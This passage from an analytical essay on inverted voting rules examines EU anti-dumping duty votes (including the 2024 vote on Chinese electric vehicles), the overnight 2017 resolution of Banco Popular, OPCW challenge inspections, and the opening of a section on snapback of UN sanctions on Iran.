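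The vote takes up very little of those 15 months. As with WTO rulings, most of the time goes to the investigation. Sander Tordoir, an economist at a London think tank, called the EU's case-by-case defences "too slow and too piecemeal" in the Centre for European Reform's *EU anti-dumping moves against China too little, too late, critics say* (2026). A policy paper on the news site Table.Media attributes delays to a surge in cases and recommends more staff.

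### How the vote changed

Until the mid-1990s, a definitive duty needed a qualified majority in favour. An amending regulation (available in the legal database Lexploria) then lowered this to a simple majority, meaning more than half of all member states. With 15 members, a duty needed eight votes, and an abstention had the same effect as a no.

Some duties failed for this reason. In May 1997 the Council let a duty on cotton fabrics lapse and told Eurocoton, the industry's association, that it had found no simple majority in favour, according to a judgment in BAILII, a database of court rulings. A proposal on unbleached cotton fabrics failed in October 1998, six days before the legal time limit for the investigation, according to another judgment in BAILII. In May 2000 the Council turned down a duty that the electronics company Philips wanted. Philips sued, and *Koninklijke Philips Electronics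 NV v Council of the European Union* (2005), a judgment of the Court of First Instance, dealt with the Council's obligation to give reasons, which is awkward when a proposal fails because several governments took no position.

These three failures are known because disappointed companies sued, so they don't show how often proposals failed. But governments considered the problem serious enough to change the rule. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2004/461* (2004), they changed it because abstentions could sink a proposal. From 20 March 2004, a duty passed unless a simple majority of governments rejected it within a month. Denmark and Sweden voted against the change, according to Agence Europe's *Council adopts regulation clarifying decision procedure on anti-dumping or compensatory measures* (2004).

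The timing probably mattered because the EU was about to grow from 15 members to 25, which would have raised the number of yes votes needed from eight to 13. A larger EU would also have meant more abstentions, since a government has little reason to take a side when its country neither makes nor buys much of a product.

According to its own text, the 2004 regulation leaves the roles of the Commission and the Council unchanged. This is true if every state votes for or against. Rejecting a duty takes 13 of the 25 members, so a duty needs 25 − 13 + 1 = 13 states that don't reject it, the same number as before. Inverting a simple majority in a body with an odd number of members changes only the effect of abstaining or failing to vote.

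Ten years later, Regulation 37/2014 reduced governments' power to stop a duty. It moved the decision from the Council to a committee of national representatives and applied the procedures of Regulation 182/2011, the EU's general law on such committees. Stopping a duty now takes a qualified majority.

Crombez and Vangerven's model helps show how much difference this makes. Its simplest version works like the earlier agenda-setter example, with the Commission as the proposer and no duty as the fallback. Suppose all 27 states vote and their ideal duties are 1%, 2%, and so on up to 27%. The highest duty that can pass is 26% if adoption takes 15 states, 28% under either version of the simple majority, and 30% if rejection takes 15 states. The four rules give similar results when only the number of states counts. The larger differences come from abstentions and from the requirement that the states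 rejecting a duty represent 65% of the EU's population.

### The committee and the appeal

Each member state has one representative on the committee. A Commission official chairs it but has no vote. A committee vote under Article 5 of Regulation 182/2011 has four possible results.

| Committee vote on a definitive duty | What the Commission does |
| --- | --- |
| Qualified majority in favour | It must adopt the duty |
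| Qualified majority against | It may not adopt the duty, but can submit an amended text or appeal |
| Neither, and no simple majority against | It may adopt the duty |
| Neither, but a simple majority against | It must consult governments and go to the appeal committee |

The appeal committee represents the same governments, usually at a higher level, and uses the same qualified majority. The Commission may impose the duty unless the committee reaches that majority against it. Fourteen of the 27 states can therefore force a second round, but they can't stop the duty unless a fifteenth joins them and together they represent 65% of the population. Under the regulation's recitals, the Commission should pay particular attention to governments' views on these duties, but this doesn't prevent it from proceeding.

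When the committee reaches no qualified majority for or against the duty, the Commission still has to decide whether to adopt it. A deficit fine, by contrast, counts as a Council decision once the ten days run out.

It is hard to tell how often governments have stopped a duty since 2004. Of Crombez and Vangerven's 186 cases, 103 led to definitive duties, but governments did not necessarily block the other 83. The Commission may have found no dumping, for instance, or the industry may have withdrawn its complaint. The Council could impose a definitive duty only if the Commission proposed it, so the lower number of cases with provisional duties, 91, doesn't show that the Commission is less protectionist than the governments, as Crombez and Vangerven suggest it might be.

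### The vote on Chinese electric cars

In October 2023 the Commission opened an investigation into Chinese subsidies for electric cars. It found the subsidies unfair and proposed duties of up to 35.3% for five years, on top of the normal 10% (Fortune, 2024). The committee voted on 4 October 2024. The EU doesn't publish these votes, but the news service MLex obtained them the same day, and Cleary Trade Watch's *Definitive Duties Adopted by the EU on Chinese Battery Electric Vehicles* (2024) lists them by country. The percentages, from Automotive World's *Is the EU's EV tariff vote a fatal signal for Western OEMs*, match the states' shares of the EU's population.

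| Vote | Member states | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For (10) | Bulgaria, Denmark, Estonia, France, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Poland | 45.99% |
| Abstained (12) | Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Finland, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal, Romania, Spain, Sweden | 31.36% |
| Against (5) | Germany, Hungary, Malta, Slovakia, Slovenia | 22.65% |

The same votes would have defeated the duties under the rule in force before 2004. The next table shows how many of the 12 abstaining governments would have had to vote differently to change the result under each rule, applied to today's 27 members.

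| Rule | Threshold | Result | Switches needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified majority to adopt (until the mid-1990s) | 15 states with 65% in favour | Fails | At least 5 to yes |
| Simple majority to adopt (until 2004) | 14 in favour | Fails | 4 to yes |
| Simple majority to reject (2004–14) | 14 against | Passes | 9 to no |
| Qualified majority to reject (since 2014) | 15 states with 65% against | Passes | All 12 would not be enough |

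Szczudlik (2024), in *In Landmark Decision, EU to Impose Definitive Tariffs on Chinese EVs*, points out that abstentions worked in practice as votes in favour, which is how the rule treats them. But the duties would still have taken effect if all 12 governments that abstained had voted no. The 17 states then opposed would have had only 54% of the EU's population, so they would also have needed a large supporter of the duties, such as France or Italy, to change sides.

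The abstentions did spare the Commission an appeal. If nine of the 12 abstaining governments had voted no, a simple majority would have opposed the duties and triggered one. The minimum waits are 14 days before the text goes to the appeal committee and 14 more before the committee meets, so it would have met on 1 November at the earliest. The Commission had to publish the duties by 30 October, according to Shipping Telegraph's *EU countries vote to impose tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles*. Regulation 182/2011 gives priority to such deadlines, so the Commission could presumably have shortened the waits, but it would have been hurrying the duties through despite objections from more than half of the governments.

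The committee neither approved nor rejected the duties, so the Commission used its power to adopt them. Automotive World reports that the Commission cast the deciding vote, but it had no vote. Ten of the 27 governments had voted for the proposal, which was more than the rule required, and the Commission announced that it had "the necessary support from EU countries".

### Why abstaining was attractive

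China had given governments good reasons not to vote openly for the duties. Chinese officials visited many member states in the months before the vote, and China opened trade investigations into European pork and dairy, according to CSIS's *Slamming the Brakes*. Four days after the vote, China announced temporary anti-dumping measures on European brandy from 11 October, according to Trivium China's *EU says “Yes” to tariffs on Chinese EVs* (2024). Those measures mainly affected France, which had voted for the duties. But China had been investigating brandy since January, so the timing is only weak evidence that it was punishing France for its vote.

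Suppose a government thinks the duties are worth €100 million to its economy but expects a public yes vote to cost its exporters €20 million. Under the pre-2004 rule, an abstention counted against the duties, so a yes vote helped only if it was decisive. If the government puts the chance of that at 10%, a yes vote has an expected gain of €10 million and a cost of €20 million, so it abstains. If enough governments reason the same way, the duties fail even though most governments wanted them to pass.

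Under the inverted rule, a government that wants the duties can abstain and still get them. A yes vote can also help form a qualified majority in favour, which would oblige the Commission to act, but support was far below that level. Governments that voted yes anyway may have wanted credit from their own industries, or wanted to show China that the EU was serious.

Fear of retaliation probably explains some of the abstentions. Slovak diplomats told Eunews that governments were worried about trade with China and countermeasures. But some governments may also have abstained because they opposed the duties and expected to lose, a pattern Novak found among ministers in the Council. An abstention alone doesn't show which motive a government had. Voting no could win approval at home. Germany's car industry association said its government had sent the "right signal", according to ABC News' *EU countries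 vote to impose duties on China EVs*.

For the same reason, the comparison of the four rules is not a prediction of how governments would have voted under each. If abstaining had still counted against the duties, four of the 12 governments that abstained might well have voted yes.

### Why foreign firms pay and governments don't

The Council had been using reverse majority voting for import duties for seven years when the EU extended it to fiscal rules during the euro crisis. The summary of *The Euro crisis and the state of European democracy* (De Witte, Héritier and Trechsel, 2013) nevertheless lists the "invention" of this voting method among the crisis's innovations. One of the book's chapters, by Van Aken and Artige, covers import duties alongside WTO rulings and deficit fines. The chapter appeared less than 18 months after the fiscal rule took effect, when the Commission hadn't yet used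 it. Since then, WTO members have continued to adopt rulings and the EU has continued to impose duties, but no euro country has paid a fine for failing to correct its deficit.

The voting thresholds can't explain the difference between duties and fines. The Commission proposes both, and a fine is if anything harder to reject, because opponents need 72% of the voting states, compared with 55% for a duty.

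Part of the explanation is that, before the vote, the Commission opens a trade investigation and finds dumping on its own authority, whereas ministers have to make the finding for a deficit fine. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ministers made that finding against Spain and Portugal in 2016 and neither country paid a fine.

Who the target is probably matters more. Every euro government could one day face a deficit fine, so each has a reason to be lenient with the others. A Chinese carmaker will never have a seat on the committee, so it can't return the favour in a later vote. China can threaten European exporters, but in October 2024 that threat produced far more abstentions than votes against the duties.

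Duties also have organised supporters. An industry asks for the duty, supplies evidence, lobbies its government, and can go to court if the Council refuses, as Eurocoton and Philips did. Nobody files a complaint about another country's deficit, and the people who would benefit from stricter budgets are scattered across the euro area. Crombez and Vangerven suggest that governments also accept duties that hurt them because each expects protection in the industries it cares about. Fines offer no such exchange, because a government gains little from another country's fine and risks paying one itself.

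The Commission can also defend a duty in public more easily than a deficit fine. It can present the duty as protection for European workers, whereas a fine takes money from a government that is already short of it. European car buyers and German manufacturers that build cars in China do pay part of the cost of the duties. Yet only four other governments joined Germany, the EU's largest member, in voting against them.

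## Closing a failing bank overnight in the euro area

In June 2017 the EU closed a large Spanish bank and sold it in a single night. When such a bank is about to fail, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, can cancel its shares, impose losses on its investors and find it a new owner, so that customers can still use their accounts the next morning. Lawyers call this resolution. On paper, the Board's plan takes effect unless the European Commission or the Council objects within 24 hours, compared with ten days for a deficit fine.

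### The 24-hour window

Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 806/2014* (2014) sets out the procedure. The EU amended the regulation in 2019 and 2026, but the original text governed Banco Popular's resolution in 2017.

The Board can act only if the bank is failing or likely to fail, no private or supervisory measure has a reasonable prospect of saving it in time, and resolution is necessary in the public interest. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's large banks, normally decides whether a bank is failing or likely to fail. If it hesitates, the Board can announce that it intends to decide this itself, and can do so if the ECB hasn't acted within three days, so the ECB can't stall the procedure by doing nothing.

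The 24 hours start when the Board sends its plan, known as the resolution scheme, to the Commission.

| Deadline | Step | Grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | The Commission can ask the Council to step in | Resolution is not in the public interest, or the scheme should take a materially different amount from the Single Resolution Fund, which banks pay for |
| 24 hours | The Council votes on that request by simple majority | The same |
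| 24 hours | The Commission endorses the scheme or objects to it | Any other point on which the Board had discretion |
| 8 more hours | The Board amends the scheme | The reasons given by the Commission or Council |

National governments have very little power over the closure of a failing bank. They can object only if the Commission asks the Council to vote. Even then, 14 of the 27 governments must vote to object, and they may have only 12 hours. The Council of the European Union's *Decision 2016 228* (2016) provides for a written vote because the deadline is so tight.

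Governments also can't vote to leave the bank alone. If the Council finds that resolution isn't in the public interest, the bank is wound up under national law. This bad fallback strengthens the proposer, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, because most governments would probably accept a flawed sale rather than let a large bank be liquidated.

### The night of 6 June 2017

Banco Popular lost almost €3.5 billion in 2016, and its customers withdrew their deposits in waves in spring 2017. On 5 June it asked the Bank of Spain for emergency loans twice. The Bank of Spain provided part of the money and then said it could provide no more. On 6 June the European Central Bank (ECB) found that Banco Popular was failing or likely to fail (*ECB determined Banco Popular Español S.A. was failing or likely to fail*, 2017). The ECB expected the bank to become unable to meet its obligations by 7 June at the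 latest.

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, reconstructed the night in a judgment of June 2022, available in BAILII.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 6 June, hour not stated | The ECB makes its finding |
| 6 June, 18:59 | The Commission receives a draft of the scheme |
| Midnight | The deadline for bids passes |
| 7 June, 00:33 | The Commission receives another draft |
| 03:12 | Banco Santander offers €1 for the bank |
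| Between 03:12 and 05:13 | The Board adopts the scheme |
| 05:13 | The Board sends the scheme to the Commission |
| 06:30 | The Commission endorses it, and it enters into force |
| 07:00 | Markets open |

The judgment doesn't give a time for the Board's decision either, but the scheme relies on Santander's offer, so the Board must have adopted the scheme after 03:12.

The scheme cancelled all of Banco Popular's shares, which had a face value of €2.1 billion, and wiped out its riskiest bonds. It turned the next riskiest bonds into new shares and transferred those to Santander for €1. Spain's resolution authority, FROB, carried out the transfer the same day. The Single Resolution Board (2017) announced that Banco Popular would operate normally as part of Santander with immediate effect.

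### Five weeks of preparation

The authorities had been preparing for that night since early May. On 2 May the Board told the Commission that Banco Popular was short of cash and might need resolution. The two met several times from 22 May, and daily from 30 May. On 23 May the Board hired the accounting firm Deloitte to value the bank, and the next day it used its legal power to demand the bank's data. A bank can't refuse such a demand on grounds of professional secrecy.

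The Board also had a list of possible buyers, because Banco Popular had been trying to sell itself since April. On 3 June the Board told FROB to contact five of them. Two dropped out and the ECB excluded a third. Santander and BBVA, another Spanish bank, got access to confidential data on 5 June. BBVA withdrew the following day, leaving Santander as the only bidder.

The resolution plan that the Board had adopted for Banco Popular in December 2016 was of little use. It relied on a bail-in, which means cancelling a bank's debts or converting them into shares so that the bank can stay in business. According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024), the Board concluded in June 2017 that a bail-in no longer suited the circumstances. That was probably because a bail-in restores a bank's capital, while Banco Popular was running out of cash. The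 Board's access to data and buyers, and its working relationship with the Commission, helped more because they didn't depend on predicting how the bank would fail.

The market closure also helped the authorities, who could settle the bank's ownership before trading resumed. The General Court explained that the full 24 hours are available only for a resolution at a weekend. When a bank fails on a weekday, the authorities have to finish everything before the markets open.

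Keeping the preparations secret proved harder. On 23 May the Board's chair, Elke König, answered questions about Banco Popular on Bloomberg television. On 31 May Reuters reported that a watchdog had warned EU officials that the bank might need to be wound down. Investors later argued that these disclosures had caused the run on the bank. The General Court disagreed, noting that the bank's liquidity had already fallen below the legal minimum on 12 May. But the ECB had drawn particular attention to the deposits lost after the Reuters report, so the publicity probably made matters worse. Briefing many governments early risks a leak, but governments that learn of a scheme only when the objection period begins can hardly make an informed objection in a few hours.

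### Why the agency can't decide alone

The Commission and Council have a role in these decisions largely because of the 1958 judgment *Meroni v High Authority*. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had delegated some of its powers to outside bodies. The Court ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use judges can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make policy, which would transfer responsibility to bodies the treaties had not entrusted with it.

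According to a digest published by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the High Authority had kept the power to refuse approval of those bodies' decisions, but this did not make the arrangement lawful. That is awkward for any inverted rule in EU law, because such a rule leaves the voting members only a power to refuse. Rödl objected to the deficit fines on similar grounds.

Under its original proposal for the bank regulation, the Commission would have decided whether to resolve a bank and the Board would have carried out the decision. In October 2013 the Council's lawyers warned that some of the Board's powers still looked discretionary. The final law lets the Board write the whole scheme, but the Commission and Council make the final decision on the scheme's discretionary parts.

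Two investors in Banco Popular sued the Board over the bank's resolution scheme. The General Court found their case admissible but dismissed it, and the Commission appealed on admissibility. On 18 June 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in Case C-551/22 P that the investors couldn't sue the Board over the scheme, because it had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it. Investors can still challenge the scheme's contents, but only by suing the Commission over its endorsement.

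The Court distinguished this procedure from the one in *Meroni* because the Commission and Council can replace the Board's judgement with their own, as well as refuse the scheme. If they replace it, the Board must rewrite the scheme to match. The distinction is reasonable, though it relies on powers that are hard to use in a single night.

The Single Resolution Board may decide not to resolve a failing bank without endorsement by other EU institutions. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 11 December 2025* (2025), a case about the Latvian bank ABLV, and the Board welcomed the ruling.

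### Whether silence is enough

The regulation can be read as requiring either the Commission's endorsement of a scheme or only an absence of objections. One sentence of Article 18 allows a scheme to enter into force if neither the Commission nor the Council has objected within 24 hours, and the preamble presents a lack of objections as an alternative to approval. The European Parliament also summarised the law as meaning that a scheme takes effect within 24 hours unless the Council objects. But another sentence of the regulation requires the Commission either to endorse the scheme or to object, and in 2024 the Court called endorsement an essential element of a scheme's entry into force.

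After that judgment, the Commission's silence is probably not enough. No court has had to rule on such silence, because the Commission has endorsed schemes expressly. It did so for Banco Popular. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025) refers to another endorsement, in a case brought by Sberbank of Russia. On the same day, the Court dealt with a further Sberbank case involving an endorsement.

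A resolution scheme can take effect if the Council does not object, and the Banco Popular scheme did so without a vote by governments. In practice, however, the Commission must approve a scheme.

### Whether the Commission really checked

The investment firms Algebris and Anchorage told the General Court that the Commission had rubber-stamped the scheme, endorsing it in only 77 minutes. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017) is one page long and gives almost no reasons beyond agreeing with the Board's. It also cites the wrong article on the public interest, an error the Commission corrected that December. The firms also argued that the Commission had used an urgent written procedure, in which a decision counts as adopted if nobody inside the Commission objects.

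The General Court rejected the complaint because the Commission had taken part since May. As a permanent observer, the Commission could see all the Board's documents. Its experts had supplied a template for the scheme and were in the Board's offices on 6 June to help write it. The judges also accepted that a decision to endorse can rely on the Board's reasons without repeating them.

This is convincing evidence that the Commission knew what it was approving, but weaker evidence of an independent check, because officials who helped write a scheme are badly placed to find fault with it. By 05:13 an objection would also have been very damaging. The Board would have had eight hours to amend the scheme, but markets were due to open in less than two, and the ECB expected the bank to run out of money that day. The Commission did have influence, but it must have used most of it before the formal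 window opened.

### The cost of acting fast

Deloitte had two weeks to value Banco Popular. Its best estimate was minus €2 billion, within a range from minus €8.2 billion to plus €1.3 billion. Santander bought the bank for €1. If the highest figure was right, the bank was worth €1.3 billion when its investors lost it.

The regulation allows a provisional valuation in an emergency and calls for a definitive one as soon as practicable. In September 2018 the Board refused to carry out the definitive valuation, and Aeris Invest, a former shareholder, sued (General Court, *Action brought on 5 October 2018*, 2018). The regulation lets the Board use a higher valuation to restore claims after a bail-in, or to require extra payment from a publicly controlled bridge bank. It has no similar provision for a private buyer, so a new valuation might not have changed anything for investors.

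Investors have a right to compensation if they lost more than they would have in an ordinary insolvency. Deloitte made that comparison too, in June 2018. The Single Resolution Board's *SRB decides no compensation due to Banco Popular shareholders and creditors* (2020), published almost three years after the sale, concluded that insolvency would not have left investors better off. Investors accused Deloitte of bias, but judges upheld its work in November 2023, according to Euronews (2023).

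The lawsuits over the resolution itself took even longer. The General Court did not dismiss the five lead cases until June 2022, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme* (2022). Aeris complained on appeal that it had to sue without seeing the full decision, because the Board had blacked out parts of the published version, including data on the bank's cash shortage. The Board released fuller versions in 2018, after the lawsuits had begun.

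By then the sale was practically impossible to undo. Santander had absorbed Banco Popular in September 2018, and it asked the Court of Justice to preserve the sale even if Aeris won. The purchase also carried some risk for Santander. In September 2025 the Court ruled that Santander must answer for certain claims that investors had filed against Banco Popular before the resolution (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Banco Popular*, 2025).

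Courts can still award money after an irreversible decision. That is a tolerable remedy for shareholders, whose losses are financial, but it would be less help to anyone harmed in other ways.

### Three banks in ten years

As of April 2026, the Single Resolution Board listed three resolved banks: Banco Popular and, in 2022, the Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries of Russia's Sberbank. The Board took until December 2024 to decide that the Slovenian bank's shareholder was owed no compensation (Single Resolution Board, *Decision determining whether compensation needs to be granted to the shareholders affected*, 2024).

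The Single Resolution Board left several other failing banks to national insolvency law, including two in the Italian region of Veneto and two in Latvia. It found that Latvia's PNB Banka provided no critical functions and that its failure was unlikely to threaten financial stability.

The European Parliament and Council's *Amending Regulation (EU) No 806/2014 as regards early intervention measures* (2026) describes the EU's resolution framework as "seldom resorted to". Member states often dealt with smaller failing banks under national rules instead, sometimes with taxpayers' money. The legislators blamed this partly on how authorities used their discretion in judging the public interest, and partly on the risk that depositors would have to bear losses before a bank could get outside funding.

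There have been few resolution schemes because the Board decided against resolution in most cases, and no other body had a vote on that decision. As with deficit fines, most cases ended before there was anything to object to. Neither the Commission nor the Council is known to have blocked a scheme.

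## Chemical weapons inspections that only a three-quarters vote can stop

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any of the 193 member states can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, whereas only the Single Resolution Board can start the process of closing a euro-area bank. The inspection, called a challenge inspection, goes ahead unless three quarters of a council of governments vote against it. No government has asked for one since the Convention took effect in April 1997.

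### Thirty-one votes in 12 hours

A government that suspects a violation sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention. The Council, made up of 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, it may do so only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the Convention, so it cannot stop an inspection just because it thinks the suspicion is probably mistaken.

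Three quarters of the Council's 41 members is 30.75, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The inspection goes ahead if at least 11 members (41 − 31 + 1) don't vote to reject it. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote, but the threshold stays at 31 because it is a share of all the Council's members. If one of the two states is on the Council, ten other members are enough to protect the inspection, or nine if both are. Members that abstain or miss the meeting in effect support the inspection, as the international lawyer Masahiko Asada points out in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006).

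The Council may have to vote without knowing exactly where the inspectors would go. The request must specify the country, the point of entry, and the size and type of the site, but the requesting state can supply the exact location later.

### From request to access

The Director-General acknowledges a request within an hour and starts preparations once the request meets the formal requirements. The Council's deliberations must not delay the inspectors. The table gives the main deadlines, counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country, from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

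| Hours after arrival | Latest time for each step |
| --- | --- |
| −12 | The accused state receives the request and the location |
| 12 | The accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The accused state accepts the proposed boundary of the site or offers another |
| 36 | Inspectors reach the boundary |
| 108 | Inspectors get access inside it |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the accused state agrees to extend it |

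The accused state therefore has up to 120 hours between hearing of the request and letting inspectors in. For some sites that it has declared to the OPCW, the inspection must start within 27 hours of the inspectors' arrival, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006).

Even then, the accused state can limit the inspectors' access. It can cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and restrict what samples are tested for, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation.

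Some arms control experts thought five days was acceptable because chemical weapons production leaves traces that are hard to clean up. That argument is much weaker for a few drums or vials than for a factory. Until inspectors reach the site's boundary, the accused state may be the only one monitoring the exits.

A final report is due within 30 days of the inspection. The Council then considers whether there was a violation and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it did abuse that right, it may have to pay some of the costs.

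### Red light and green light

Arms control lawyers call this a "red light" design. Under a "green light" design, an inspection would need the Council's approval.

The red light suits an inspection meant to deter cheating. Asada argues that deterrence depends on a real possibility of inspection at any time, which a potential violator would have less reason to fear if friendly states could block approval. Under the red light, opponents have to show the Council that the request is abusive, whereas an approval vote would require the requesting state to persuade a majority that its suspicion was serious, perhaps by revealing intelligence. Governments gave up control over whether an inspection starts, but in return they kept considerable control over what inspectors see once they arrive.

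The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, allows an inspection only if its own 51-seat Executive Council approves it. Under Article IV, the Council has 96 hours to decide on a request, and at least 30 members must vote in favour (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

Suppose 25 of the 51 members support an inspection, 16 abstain and 10 oppose it. The inspection would fail by five votes under the test-ban rule. Under a three-quarters red-light rule, stopping it would take 39 votes, so it would go ahead even if all 16 abstainers joined the opponents.

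The test-ban rule has no record of use to compare, because the treaty has never entered into force. The treaty's monitoring network was about 90% complete in March 2024, but on-site inspections were still unavailable, as the head of the treaty's organisation said in a speech published by Scoop.

### A request that could hardly have failed

Robert Mathews recalls in Thakur and Haru's book that in the early 1990s some people expected at least three or four challenge inspections a year. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that no member had requested one by July 2025. Nor had anyone requested an investigation of alleged use, which is a separate procedure under the Convention. There has been no report of a challenge inspection request since, although there was an obvious occasion for one in 2026.

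On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accused Russia of murdering the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had died in an Arctic penal colony two years earlier. Their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin known from Ecuadorian frogs, in samples from his body. Four days later a Washington think tank urged OPCW members to push for an investigation in Russia, including inspections of suspected weapons sites (FDD's *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026)). Inspecting those sites without Russia's consent would presumably have required a challenge inspection.

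The five governments chose a milder procedure, asking the Council on 5 March to obtain clarification from Russia, which had ten days to answer. Russia replied on 13 March, and France sent a follow-up letter on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The governments haven't said whether they considered a challenge inspection.

If they did, the vote can't have stopped them. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) lists France, Germany and Britain as Council members in March, and Russia only as an observer. If all five accusers had made the request together, those three would have lost their votes, leaving 38 members. Russia's supporters would have needed 31 votes to stop the inspection, so eight members could have protected it by withholding theirs. The Council included eight other EU states, as well as Ukraine and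 the United States.

Winning a vote to approve the inspection would have been much harder. The share of votes the test-ban treaty requires would come to 25 of the Council's 41 seats. Including the accusers, the Council had ten EU members and about seven others likely to side with them, so the accusers would have needed about eight more votes.

The inverted rule had therefore removed the obstacle at the vote, but no government was willing to start the procedure.

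### Why governments hold back

Fear of retaliation is a plausible reason. In October 2021, 45 countries led by Britain gave Russia ten days to answer questions about Navalny's poisoning with a nerve agent (Quinn, 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). Russia responded on 7 October with its own formal questions to Britain, Germany, France and Sweden (Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation, 2021). The Trench's *OPCW* reports that neither side was satisfied with the answers.

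That exchange didn't stop the same four countries from questioning Russia again in 2026. But admitting foreign inspectors to a defence laboratory could be far more burdensome than answering a letter. The red light makes this problem worse, because a retaliatory request is as hard to block as the original one. Britain could call a Russian request abusive, but would still need 31 other governments to vote to stop it.

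The United States has a particular reason to worry about retaliatory requests. Its 1998 law implementing the Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, but the Convention gives members no right to refuse. Such a request could force the president to choose between admitting the inspectors and openly breaking the treaty.

Governments may also fear that inspectors will find nothing. Asada warns that the public could take an empty search as proof of innocence, which would make it harder for the accusing government to justify acting alone. This explanation fits the Navalny case especially well, because it takes very little poison to kill one person, two years had passed, and the accusers would have had to name a particular site. It is weaker for a suspected factory or a large stockpile, where inspectors should have more to find.

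Softer procedures also partly explain why states have not used challenge inspections. The OPCW has sent ad hoc missions to countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. A challenge inspection adds little when the country invites the experts in. In November 2026 Russia was discussing an expert visit to its own territory over alleged Ukrainian use of toxic substances, according to the state news agency Sputnik. A government that wants to accuse another can therefore get a technical mission without demanding access to the other's territory.

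The softer procedures are a poor substitute for an inspection when a country does not cooperate. Mauritania, Chad and Benin asked Sudan for clarification in 2025, and Sudan answered. But in March 2026 Britain was still pressing Sudan to release the findings of Sudan's own investigation, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

Under Article IX, states should try consultation first "whenever possible", but this doesn't limit their right to request a challenge inspection. Asada is therefore right that they needn't exhaust the softer options, though some members consider these inspections a last resort. No government requested one after the 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people, but Greengarden (2020) examined the possibility in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

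The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but that can't fully explain why no inspection has been carried out. Even governments that believe a violation has happened don't ask for one. In 2003 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding chemical weapons but didn't request an inspection. Britain argued in the OPCW's debates that inspections would deter better if members used them regularly. India objected that entering another's house shouldn't become a casual, routine activity.

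Practical gaps could also slow inspectors. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not designated a point of entry, and only 51 had given permanent standing clearance for special flights. These gaps are probably more a result than a cause of the procedure going unused, since governments have little reason to prepare for inspections that nobody requests.

### A state or a technical body

States start inverted procedures when they have enough to gain. WTO members, for example, regularly file complaints to help their own exporters. The benefits of a challenge inspection, however, are spread across the Convention's members, while the requesting state bears most of the diplomatic strain and the risk of retaliation. A large membership further weakens the incentive to request an inspection, because each government can wait for another to act.

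In October 2025 the OPCW's Director-General told the Council that the organisation's own experts, the Secretariat, "cannot initiate any investigation" (OPCW (2025)), so only member states can start one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has more freedom. After finding a secret Iraqi programme at undeclared sites, it drew up an agreement in 1997 that lets its inspectors visit places in participating countries to resolve questions about the information they have received. Asada notes that such a visit doesn't require a specific suspicion of a violation.

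Chemical weapons negotiators rejected a similar British proposal, made in 1989, for inspections that a state could request without alleging a breach. Developing countries thought these too close to challenge inspections and didn't want more visits to their factories. South Africa suggested a purely technical procedure in 2000. Asada later proposed that a government request an inspection in a friendly country over a technical question, just to establish the practice, but twenty years later no government has tried it.

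A technical body that requests an inspection has no laboratories for the accused state to inspect in return and no exports to protect. It can also apply the same criteria to every country, which makes a request less of a political accusation. But it depends on governments for money, appointments and often intelligence, and it may be reluctant to use its power against them. In 2016, when the European Commission was required to make a recommendation on fining Spain and Portugal, it recommended a fine of zero. A duty to request inspections would have to specify the finding that triggers a request and leave the body little room to avoid making it. Challenge inspections, which also appear in a draft AI treaty, rely on a government to make the request.

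## The return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025

In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany started a procedure that would restore UN sanctions on Iran unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. They knew that Russia and China objected. The sanctions returned thirty days later, without a vote to reimpose them.

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. From 2006 the Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with those five countries, Germany and the EU, accepting limits on the programme in return for an end to the sanctions. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which also set out how the sanctions could be restored, through a mechanism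 diplomats call snapback.

### How the resolution reversed the veto

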